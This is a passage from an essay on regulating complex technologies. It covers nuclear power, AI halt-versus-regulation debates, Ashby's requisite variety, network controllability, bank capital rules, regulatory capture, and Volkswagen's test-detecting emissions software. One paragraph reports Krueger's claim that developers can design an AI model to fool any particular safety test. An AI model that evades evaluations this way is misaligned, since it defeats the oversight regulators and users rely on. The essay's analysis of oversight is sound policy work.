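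Forsyth and colleagues modelled where the extra cost came from. They attribute 47.7 per cent of it to redoing work, 30.1 per cent to low productivity, 18.2 per cent to financing and the rest to supply delays. Of the cost of redoing work, they attribute 42.7 per cent to design and management, 36.1 per cent to the regulator and 21.2 per cent to construction subcontractors. These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on the model's assumptions. For example, the model assumes that the regulator caused all the rework that came from starting with an unfinished design, and the split depends on how competent the modellers assumed the other parties to be. An older federal study, which they cite, has firmer evidence about management. It covered 67 reactors and found that costs were 35 per cent lower where the owner managed construction itself, although companies able to do that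 may already have been better at building things.

Demand and finance mattered too. American electricity use had been doubling roughly every ten years, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, leaving utilities with plants on order that they no longer needed. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Borrowing then became very expensive. Forsyth and colleagues' model uses a 4 per cent interest rate, far below what builders paid in the 1980s, so it probably understates the effect of finance. More recently, nuclear power has had to compete with cheap natural gas. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* concludes that plants as expensive as the latest Western ones would not be competitive even if the government taxed fossil fuels for the damage they do.

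Regulation was probably a major cause of the halt, but the industry was already losing customers and struggling to manage its own projects. The same rules might have stopped much less construction if demand had kept doubling. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' post of Heninger's essay raises a related doubt about AI. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would give up visible benefits by restricting it and may be harder to persuade.

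Other countries have had more success at steering nuclear power. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model. This fits the arithmetic, since a single experienced builder has fewer organisations to coordinate, and its chance of getting each step right should rise with practice. China, Japan and South Korea have built plants faster than the global median since 1990, but few independently checked cost figures exist for them.

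### Other technologies that people held back

Heninger gives several more examples of technologies that people held back for decades. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, although no law explicitly forbids it. Regulation has almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Authorities in China arrested a researcher who had genetically modified human embryos that became babies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three of Heninger's investigations, describes social norms as a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforceable regulation.

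These examples show that long halts happen, but not how often attempts to halt a technology succeed, because Heninger searched for technologies that people had resisted. He acknowledges that most technologies face no ban and that effective bans take a concerted effort. One of his examples also shows that a treaty can fail, since the Soviet Union agreed not to develop biological weapons and went on developing them. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, so it is much more useful to someone who wants to delay a technology for a generation than to someone who wants to stop it permanently.

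### Whether stopping AI would be easier than regulating it

In spring 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger applied this asymmetry to AI policy. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (Krueger, 2026) responds to people who consider a halt too difficult and therefore propose milder measures, such as compulsory safety tests. Krueger defines stopping as an international treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. He argues that such a treaty would be an easier way than regulation to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, leaving aside the politics of getting countries to agree to it.

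Krueger imagines a different treaty, in which the United States and China allow some AI work to continue, and considers how it could fail. The two countries would first have to agree on which computations to permit. They might let people use existing models and forbid further training, but developers can still make those models more capable by giving them better tools and instructions. The treaty could also restrict what people ask the models to do, but a user could break a forbidden task into permitted pieces.

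If the list of permitted work had to change, the countries would need standards for deciding what to add. Krueger says no set of tests can establish that a model will not "go rogue", and that developers can design a model to fool any particular test. Each country would want tests that favoured its own models, and the two countries might disagree about what counts as safe.

The remaining hardware is another weakness. A country with data centres full of chips could leave the treaty and immediately put them to forbidden uses. Training a more powerful model might take months, but fine-tuning an existing one (giving it a short additional round of training) could take days. If nobody had the chips or the factories to make them, a country that broke the treaty would first have to rebuild the supply chain, and other countries would probably have years to negotiate.

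Each of these agreements is another step that has to go right, so the argument has the same form as the multiplication. A halt removes several steps, but not all. Krueger accepts that inspectors would have to look for hidden chips under either treaty, and thinks their job is harder if factories keep producing more. A halt also has to define what it bans, and one commenter in the debate asks where a ban on research would draw the line between AI and general progress in hardware, algorithms or computational neuroscience. And the milder treaty in Krueger's comparison is exceptionally demanding, because it has to reassure two rivals who each fear that the other will gain control of the future. By contrast, a rule that makes companies label AI-generated pictures can fail fairly often and still be worth having.

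Several commenters replied that a halt might be easy to enforce and still be nearly impossible to get anyone to adopt. One, writing under Krueger's post, thought governments could introduce mandatory safety standards in time, but that support for a hard pause was far from mature. Leaving politics aside is also a problem for Krueger's argument, because a country's reasons for refusing to sign a treaty are much the same as its reasons for breaking one. If those reasons count against regulation, they should also count against a halt. Krueger addresses the politics separately in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, which argues that people who call the removal of advanced chips too extreme often don't reason as though the danger were real, even when they believe it is.

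Manheim (2026), in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, largely agrees with Krueger about the greatest dangers but thinks the comparison creates an unnecessary conflict between treaties and regulation. A treaty would be a clumsy way to deal with fraud or discrimination by AI systems, and one country's domestic law cannot end a race between great powers. Domestic regulation can also produce the audits and enforcement staff that a treaty would later need. Krueger answered that he did not mean to set the two against each other. His claim, which is narrower than the title suggests and easier to defend, is that stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation strong enough to slow AI significantly.

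### Lost benefits and work that moves elsewhere

A government that bluntly blocks a technology also loses whatever good it would have done. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that rejecting nuclear power causes some countries net losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives each year. The ease of blocking is a danger as well as an advantage, because a government can do this kind of harm unintentionally, without anyone having decided it was worth it.

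Grace thinks that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, and that a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long. This should persuade people who share her estimate of the danger, but those who think a catastrophe very unlikely will give more weight to the medicines and other benefits that a halt would delay.

Blocking a technology can also move work elsewhere. Heninger thinks this happens less than people fear, because most innovation in an industry takes place in a few cities, and these clusters are hard to build. If regulation destroys a cluster, the cluster typically does not reappear in another country. He notes that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Nuclear power partly supports his view. Construction continued in Asia, but according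 to Heninger the countries now building plants still use reactor types developed before 1970. The American halt seems to have slowed new designs around the world without stopping other countries from building the old ones. He concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely and that people can send a finished system anywhere as software.

One of the commenters on Krueger's post fears that a pause would leave AI development to rogue or secret projects, while compulsory testing would keep it in companies that governments can see. That risk depends on how many others could do the work. One failure is enough to stop a single maker, but stopping a technology everywhere means stopping every capable maker, and the chance of doing so falls as their number grows. If a government has an independent 96 per cent chance of blocking each maker, its chance of blocking all of them is about 88 per cent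 with three makers and 29 per cent with thirty.

This helps explain why Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Krueger. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders, but much harder to regulate frontier model development worldwide. A government steering AI at home can inspect a hospital, fine a bank, or correct a rule that isn't working. To stop frontier development everywhere, it needs other governments to act too, including some that may expect to gain by continuing.

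## How much a regulator must know and do to steer a system with many parts

To steer a technology, a government has to notice what is happening and respond appropriately. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. This principle is known as requisite variety.

### Ashby's table game

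Ashby treated regulation as a two-player game on a table of letters. One player represents the disturbances and picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, because a well-regulated system stays in much the same condition whatever happens to it.

Suppose the table has 12 rows and 3 columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. Each letter can then appear at most three times, so the regulator can make at most three disturbances end in the same outcome. With 12 disturbances, there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. With only two responses, the regulator would get at least six outcomes, and with one response it would get twelve. Getting the same outcome every time would take at least 12 responses.

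In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby also wrote this with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

V is the variety, meaning the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ashby's everyday example was a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness, and who so needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

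The law is a fact about how letters can fit in a table, so no invention can overturn it, but it applies only under certain conditions. One is that no letter repeats within a column. If the same letter can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). With k = 4, the regulator in the example could keep all 12 disturbances to a single outcome with only three responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of Ashby's principle, attributes this kind of reduction to buffering. The containment building around a nuclear reactor is a buffer, because it can hold in radioactive material after many different accidents without a separate response to each.

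The law also gives only a minimum. A regulator may have plenty of responses, none of which produces a good outcome. The law also counts outcomes without measuring how bad they are, so a government that would be content with any of the four remaining outcomes has nothing left to fix.

The regulator must also know which disturbance it faces. Ashby set his readers an exercise in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, and fully describing each division's movements takes a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. An agency with wide legal powers but few inspectors has much the same problem.

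Many regulators learn of a disturbance only from the harm it does. Ashby compared them to a thermostat in a water bath, which reacts to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. He showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets about disturbances. It can still be very useful where harm builds gradually, as with air pollution, because small errors give warning of large ones. A reactor meltdown may happen too suddenly to give that warning.

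Requisite variety, the need for enough different responses to match the disturbances a system faces, matters much more for steering a technology than for blocking it. A government can block a technology by withholding a necessary input, whatever design, factory or manager the makers choose. But a government that wants safe reactors may need a separate response to each way a reactor can go wrong. Blocking becomes harder when makers find substitutes for the input, as they did with methamphetamine, because each substitute is a new disturbance that needs a response.

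A government can control more by hiring and delegating, because subordinates regulate on its behalf as far as they understand and share its aims. Ashby remarked that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This is true of what Hitler could attend to himself, but it leaves out the regulating his subordinates did for him. A government can also reduce the number of disturbances it has to handle. If it requires power companies to build one standard reactor, an inspector who understands one plant understands most of the next.

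### How many parts a controller must act on

Ashby's table does not show where in a system to act. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, studied that question for systems that can be drawn as networks. Each node has a number for its state, such as the amount of traffic passing through a router, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. They assumed that the states change according to

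dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the states of all the nodes, A records which nodes influence which and how strongly, u lists the signals that an outside controller sends, and B records where those signals enter. The network is controllable if some choice of signals can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. A driver node is a node that receives its own independent signal.

To find how many driver nodes a network needs, choose as many arrows as possible so that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. This is a maximum matching, M\*, and |M\*| is the number of arrows in it. A node that one of these arrows points to can get its instructions from another node, and the rest need signals from outside. For a network of N nodes, the smallest possible number of driver nodes is

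N_D = max(N − |M\*|, 1)

In a chain of five nodes, each pointing to the next, no two of the four arrows share a start or an end, so |M\*| = 4 and N_D = 5 − 4 = 1. A controller can control the whole chain by acting on the first node.

If a hub points at four other nodes, all four arrows start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them, and N_D = 5 − 1 = 4. The controller has to act on the hub and three of the others. Acting on the hub alone would change the other four nodes in fixed proportions, so the controller could not raise one while lowering another. The "max" in the formula covers networks such as a ring, where every node has a matching arrow pointing to it but the controller still has to act on one node.

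The number of parts matters less than their arrangement. A chain of 5,000 nodes needs only one driver node, meaning one that is controlled directly, while a hub connected to 4,999 other nodes needs 4,999. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of driver nodes for 37 real networks and found that it varied widely.

| Network | Nodes | Minimum share of driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger of two networks) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
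| Ownership of US companies | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Peer-to-peer internet network (largest of three) | 10,876 | 55.2% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

The researchers had expected gene networks to need few drivers, because these networks exist to control a cell, and social networks to need many. They found roughly the opposite, though some social networks, including one of votes on Wikipedia, also needed more than half of their nodes to be drivers. Sparse networks with unevenly spread links needed the most drivers, while dense networks with evenly spread links needed very few. In a large random network with an average of k links per node, the share of driver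 nodes is roughly e^(−k/2) when k is large. That is about 0.7 per cent with ten links per node and 0.005 per cent with twenty.

This result suggests that interaction between parts does not always make a system harder to control, since more links here mean fewer places where the controller must act. These places, the driver nodes, tended not to be the hubs, so the result gives little support for trying to control a system through its most prominent members.

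### The assumption about what each part does on its own

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accepted the mathematics but objected to an assumption behind it. Liu and colleagues had assumed that each node stays as it is unless something acts on it, except where the network data included a link from the node to itself. Most real things change on their own. Molecules break down, and a nerve cell returns to its resting rate when nothing stimulates it.

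The formula represents a node's tendency to fade or recover as an arrow from the node to itself. If every node has one, those arrows alone make a complete matching, and N_D falls to 1 for any network. In the hub example, suppose the other four nodes fade at different rates. Early and late pushes then affect them differently, so a controller with perfect timing could set all four by acting on the hub alone. The number of drivers falls from four to one because of an assumption that most readers of the table would not notice.

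Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that governments or engineers can control everything with one input "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and took it as a reason to doubt the method. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that a single driver may need to connect to every node in a network, so controlling a network with few drivers can still take a great deal of work.

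Cowan and colleagues point out that one input may be enough to bring a system to a chosen state, but holding several quantities steady takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. Most regulation tries to hold quantities steady. A government wants clean air every year, for example, and it usually wants cheap electricity too. This requirement is similar to Ashby's requirement for separate responses, and it still holds when the assumption about the nodes changes.

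### More handles and less effort

Cowan and colleagues thought it more useful to ask how close a system is to being uncontrollable, because a controller may need impossibly large signals to move it. Later researchers measured the effort of control as the "energy" of the signals, which is roughly their squared size added up over time. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) found that with the minimum set of driver nodes, this energy is often "unbearably large", which makes a network uncontrollable in practice even if it is controllable in theory.

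Adding drivers sharply reduces the effort. According to *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015), the energy needed for the most difficult change grows roughly as e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of nodes and N_D is the number of drivers. In a network of 100 nodes, going from 5 drivers to 10 would reduce the energy by a factor of about 22,000, and going from 10 to 20 would reduce it by another factor of about 150. The paper compared this prediction with data from several real networks, including a North European power grid, the links between Norwegian companies, and the internet in 1998.

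This result comes closest to formally supporting the argument that a government benefits from having many points of control. A controller who can act at more points needs less force, even when fewer points would be enough in principle. But the formula depends on N/N_D, the number of parts per driver. If the parts and the points of control both double, the ratio stays the same and steering gets no easier. Complexity therefore helps only if it adds points of control at a faster rate than it adds parts.

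The controller's aims matter just as much. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) cites findings that the expected energy falls exponentially as the number of drivers grows and rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final state the controller wants to set. A government that gains more points of control but also adopts more goals may therefore find control no easier. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) found that the minimum energy also grows exponentially with the number of steps between a driver and its target, so a few distant targets account for most of the energy. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) presented ways of placing drivers that require less energy than random placement, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

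None of these papers tested whether governments regulate better when they can intervene at more points. The nodes in the models accept signals of any size and in either direction, whereas a licensing office can usually only grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Unlike nodes, companies can also hire lawyers or move abroad. There is also no particular reason to expect the money, staff time or public support a regulator needs to follow the same exponential curve as energy in the models.

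The models also assume that the controller understands the system well. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, write that control typically requires an accurate map of the network, a quantitative description of how each part behaves, and the ability to influence selected parts. The formula for driver nodes was attractive because it needs only the map, but even maps are often poor. At the time, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20 per cent of the possible interactions. *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) applies the driver-node method to public policy, where maps are likely to be worse because people disagree about what influences what.

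The models overstate how much control a regulator needs. They define control as the ability to put every node into any possible state, which no sensible government wants. A government may want to keep a grid's voltage within limits without caring how much power each station produces. That takes less effort, so the 32.5 per cent figure for Texas does not mean that a regulator must give separate orders to a third of the grid.

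### Simple and complex rules for banks

Banking gives some evidence on what happens when regulators write complicated rules for a complicated system. In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave a speech called *The dog and the frisbee*, written with the economist Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant, and Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that financial regulators should also use simpler rules.

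Regulators had instead been writing longer rules and hiring more staff. The first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement on how much capital banks must have, ran to 30 pages. The second, in 2004, ran to 347, and the third, in 2010, to 616. The number of calculations for a large bank rose from single figures to several million. In 1980 Britain had one person regulating finance for roughly every 11,000 people working in it, and by 2011 it had one for every 300. In Ashby's terms, the regulators had acquired far more variety, but according to Haldane and Madouros none of them predicted the financial crisis of 2007–8.

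The rules concern a bank's capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. A bank with £4 of capital and £100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. If half of the assets are government bonds that the rules treat as riskless, and the other half count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/50, or 8 per cent. The first accord had only five risk weights, but the second allowed banks to calculate weights with their own models, which gave them a chance to exploit knowing more than the regulator.

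Haldane and Madouros compared the risk-weighted and leverage ratios of about 100 large banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis 37 of them failed, meaning they went into resolution (an official process for dealing with a failing bank) or needed government intervention. Leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower in the banks that failed than in those that survived, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups. The simplest measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much as the risk-weighted ratio.

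The result reversed in a second sample of about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for detailed risk weights to work, or the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks already had to meet a minimum, which could have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. The second explanation is a serious problem for proposals to replace the complicated rules with a leverage ratio, since the ratio might stop predicting failure once every bank had to meet a minimum.

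They tried to separate the explanations with another test on the American banks. A standard model with five kinds of indicator (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) fitted past failures well. They then estimated it from random samples and used it to predict failures among 4,279 other banks, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the full model predicted worse than each model with only one indicator, and worse than simply assuming that every bank had the average chance of failing. With samples of 1,000, it predicted better than that assumption but still worse than the model that used only liquidity.

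Models with many parameters probably run into trouble because they fit chance variation in a small sample as if it were a pattern. Banks often estimated their credit risk models from 20 to 30 years of data, which Haldane and Madouros call barely one crisis cycle. They cite a study of investment in which a complex strategy needed more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years, to do better than dividing the money equally among the assets.

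This is compatible with Ashby's proof that a regulator needs variety, because his regulator sees exactly which disturbance has arrived and knows what each response will do. A bank supervisor has to guess both from limited experience, and a rule with a million settings is little use if most of them are wrong. Capital is also the kind of buffer that relaxes Ashby's limit. It absorbs losses whether they come from mortgages, bonds or a fraudulent trader, so a supervisor who requires enough of it does not have to know which loss is coming.

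The evidence is limited because it comes from one crisis, the main comparison rests on 37 failures, and Haldane and Madouros drew it from preliminary research. Some banks that governments rescued might have survived without help. A measure that predicts failure well is not necessarily a good rule, as the American banks suggest.

The speech's policy proposals were more modest than its title. According to the Bank of England's news release *The dog and the frisbee paper by Andy Haldane*, they included more scepticism about banks' own models and a leverage ratio "on an equal footing" with the capital ratios. Britain's Building Societies Association (BSA) objected even to equal footing. Its consultation response, *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, accepts the leverage ratio as a cross-check but not as a parallel set of requirements. Building societies lend mainly on homes, which risk weights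 treat as fairly safe, so the BSA has an interest in keeping the weights. It also has a point, because a bank under a leverage ratio alone needs no more capital for a reckless loan than for a safe one. Using both ratios catches some banks that would pass one test but fail the other.

### AI as a system and AI as a product

Some writers on AI think its complexity calls for a different kind of rule. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an article from a 2025 workshop on law, technology and economics, takes its title from the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for things spread so widely in time and space that nobody can observe the whole of them. Morton's main example was global warming. The article adds AI to the class, along with nuclear waste and the internet. *Governing Hyperobjects* argues that ordinary regulation finds a harm and corrects it from outside with a tax, a liability or a rule, and that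 this works only if officials can see the thing they regulate, find its edges and act on it. According to the article, they cannot do this with AI as a whole.

The article therefore proposes building rules into the technical systems, for example through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. In Ashby's terms, this has one clear advantage, because software can check millions of transactions as they happen, while an inspector might see a few hundred afterwards. But a smart contract can respond only to conditions its programmers thought of, so it has little variety when something new happens. Developers who dislike the built-in rules may also choose a system without them unless a law stops them, and with such a law the government would be regulating from outside again.

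The article concedes that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate as an ordinary object. This weakens its case considerably, because much regulation deals with particular objects. An official can measure a car's exhaust without inspecting the whole climate. The argument is stronger for harms that arise from interactions between systems. For example, a regulator who had approved each trading program separately could have missed the danger of the 2010 flash crash.

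Governments can treat an AI rule as an intervention in a complex system without accepting any philosophy about hyperobjects. They can choose a few outcomes to control, act close to those outcomes, watch what happens and revise the rule. They can also use buffers, such as a bank's limit on how much money an AI agent can transfer in a day. The bank does not have to foresee the cause of a bad transfer, because the limit contains the loss whether it comes from a programming error, a criminal's instructions or the agent's own faulty reasoning. The limit would not stop an agent from leaking customers' records.

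The banking results also suggest caution about elaborate scores for AI risk. Frontier models have existed for only a few years and change quickly, so anyone assigning precise weights to dozens of warning signs would have even less experience to draw on than the banks had. A few simple measures would probably be more robust, but regulators first need to find ones that work. Haldane and Madouros could test the leverage ratio against 37 failed banks, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters for testing training compute, the most familiar simple measure for AI.

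## How regulated firms and other outsiders use the same complexity

The second Basel accord let banks calculate their own risk weights, which gave them a say in how strictly the rules would treat them. Most governments that regulate a complicated technology have a similar problem, because the firms know more about it than the officials do. Strikers and saboteurs can also exploit a technology's weak points, as can foreign suppliers who withhold materials in retaliation for controls on chips.

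### Why an agency may need the firm it regulates

After the crisis of 2007–8, some American reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, and some of their opponents wanted the government to do little beyond ending bailouts. Congress mostly chose a middle course, which left the structure of the industry alone and strengthened the agencies that supervised it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, built a mathematical model that helps explain why even a well-meaning agency may write rules that suit the industry. In a later version, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the model works roughly like this:

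1. A legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the legislature and the agency do not.
3. The firm chooses how much effort to put into regulating itself, for example by testing its own products.
4. The agency watches these efforts, because it has no other way to learn about the technology.
5. The agency sets its policy using whatever it has learned.

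Complexity here means that people outside the firm cannot easily tell what a policy would do. McCarty's main result is that policy ends up closer to what the firm wants as the field becomes more complex. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in policing itself, because it fears that the agency will use the investment against it. For example, a chemical company that installs sensors to find its own leaks also gives inspectors the data to justify a stricter limit. A strict agency may therefore learn less than a lenient one. Wallach points out in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that this kind of calculation might lead a legislature to prefer an agency that sympathises with the firms it regulates.

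An agency that tries to hire its own experts faces two problems. *Making Good Financial Regulation*, by Carpenter, Moss and Stinnett, cites McCarty, who notes that the financial industry pays experts a large premium and that many of them trained at schools that lean towards the industry's point of view. It also describes James Kwak's work on "cultural capture", a form of influence that needs no bribes or threats. Officials who cannot judge a complicated proposal on its merits tend to trust people they know, people of high status, or people like themselves.

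A made-up example, much simpler than McCarty's setting, shows why complexity helps the firm. Suppose the legislature and the agency both want a safety level of 10, the firm would choose 4 without regulation, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the result and what it wanted. Without regulation, the legislature's loss is (10 − 4)² = 36. An agency that writes a rule without knowing what the firm knows gets 10 on average, but any given result may be too high or too low. If its typical miss (the standard deviation) is s, its expected loss is s².

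Suppose the firm offers to explain its technology in return for a milder rule. The agency does better to accept any result within s of 10 than to refuse, so the firm can insist on 10 − s. The result is 9 for a simple technology, where s = 1, and 7 when s = 3. When s = 6, the result is 4, which the firm would have chosen anyway. The legislature then gains nothing from regulating and would save money by not creating the agency.

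The legislature may also prefer a ban. If it would lose 25 on the same scale by giving up the product altogether, it does better with a ban than with the bargain once s exceeds 5. McCarty reaches a similar conclusion about extremely complex financial products. Carpenter, Moss and Stinnett report his advice that Congress should sometimes ban them, set a simple rule that leaves officials little discretion, or deregulate, because equally complex regulation would depend too heavily on the industry. Officials can impose a ban, like other ways of blocking a technology, without relying on what the firm knows.

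Wallach objects that McCarty's results depend on two "highly questionable" assumptions. One is that an agency could learn a rule's effects accurately if it spent enough. The other is that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. Many banks, for example, did not understand their own risks in 2007. Even so, dropping these assumptions does not help the regulator much. A firm that misunderstands its own technology has less knowledge to bargain with, but an agency that relies on that firm will copy its mistakes.

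Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* offers a better reply. It cites American drug regulation as a complex field where regulation itself produces the information that officials need. A company has to test a medicine and submit the results before it can sell it. In the invented example, the agency's alternative to a bargain was to write a rule without the information it needed. A drug regulator can simply withhold approval, which prevents the company from selling the medicine, so keeping quiet no longer helps the company. The company still knows more than the regulator, but it has a reason to share what it knows because it needs approval.

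### Lobbying, and the difficulty of proving capture

Firms can also weaken a rule when the agency knows as much as they do. In a model by Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, an agency proposes a rule and the industry then works to weaken it through testimony, pressure on politicians and lawsuits. If the agency has enough discretion, the final strength of regulation is

x = x_A − β/(2α)

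where x_A is the strength the agency wants, α measures how costly lobbying is for the industry, and β measures how much each unit of lobbying hurts the agency. Suppose the agency wants 10 and β = 4. With α = 1, the result is 8. If lobbying becomes cheaper and α falls to 0.5, the result is 6. At α = 0.2 it is 0, and the industry no longer needs to lobby the agency, because the agency expects a fight and proposes nothing the industry would oppose. Counting meetings and lawsuits would then be a poor way to measure the industry's influence.

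Complexity probably lets firms get more for the money they spend on lobbying, since their lawyers can dispute more in a long rulebook than in a short one. It also gives firms a legitimate reason to take part in writing the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how California's legislators relied on industry advice to avoid writing a disastrously restrictive privacy law. When a new state agency took over enforcement, large technology firms commented on its proposed rules, funded white papers, and hired former officials to run their compliance departments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that a central AI regulator would have similar trouble with industry influence, and AI firms' control over information from their own tests would make it worse.

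None of this proves that industry usually gets its way. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term *capture* for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think people diagnose it far too readily. People often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is only one lawyer's prediction and doesn't show how the commission actually behaved.

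Even a rule that industry has weakened can be worth keeping. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, for a net gain of 40. If industry influence reduces the net gain by 25, the public still gains 15, but if it reduces the gain by 50, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter call these weak and strong capture, and suspect the strong kind is rare. McCarty's model supports their caution, because an honest agency that needs the industry's information can produce the same industry-friendly rules as a captured one.

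### Volkswagen's two sets of exhaust controls

Volkswagen used complexity more directly, by hiding a fault from its regulators. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In the standard laboratory test, a driver runs the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. Using the same pattern each time makes the test repeatable and fair to different manufacturers, but it also makes the test easy to recognise.

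Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The pattern is distinctive because a car being tested on rollers changes speed without anyone steering it. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving. As a result, cars that passed in the laboratory emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

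The fraud was discovered by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, and asked researchers at West Virginia University to measure their emissions. The researchers drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A BMW mostly met the emissions standard, but a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits this 2014 work with raising the questions that led regulators to the software.

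The measurements did not show why the cars polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but further tests by California's air regulator still found too much pollution. Federal and Californian officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the discrepancy, and in September 2015 it admitted the deception. As with medicines, the permit gave regulators leverage because the company could not sell the new cars without it.

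Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008 might be affected. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, put their emissions at 10 to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or modifying cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay another $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

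Regulators did not need to understand millions of lines of engine software to catch Volkswagen, because anyone with the right instruments could compare a car's tailpipe emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. American regulators already knew about this kind of deception, having settled in 1998 with seven makers of heavy diesel engines over software that behaved differently on the road. Volkswagen's cars still passed emissions tests for years. Regulators had the technical means to catch the company much earlier, but they did not routinely test passenger diesels on the road.

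### What the regulator delegated on the Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders would have found it much harder to measure the fault in Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The version that went into service relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

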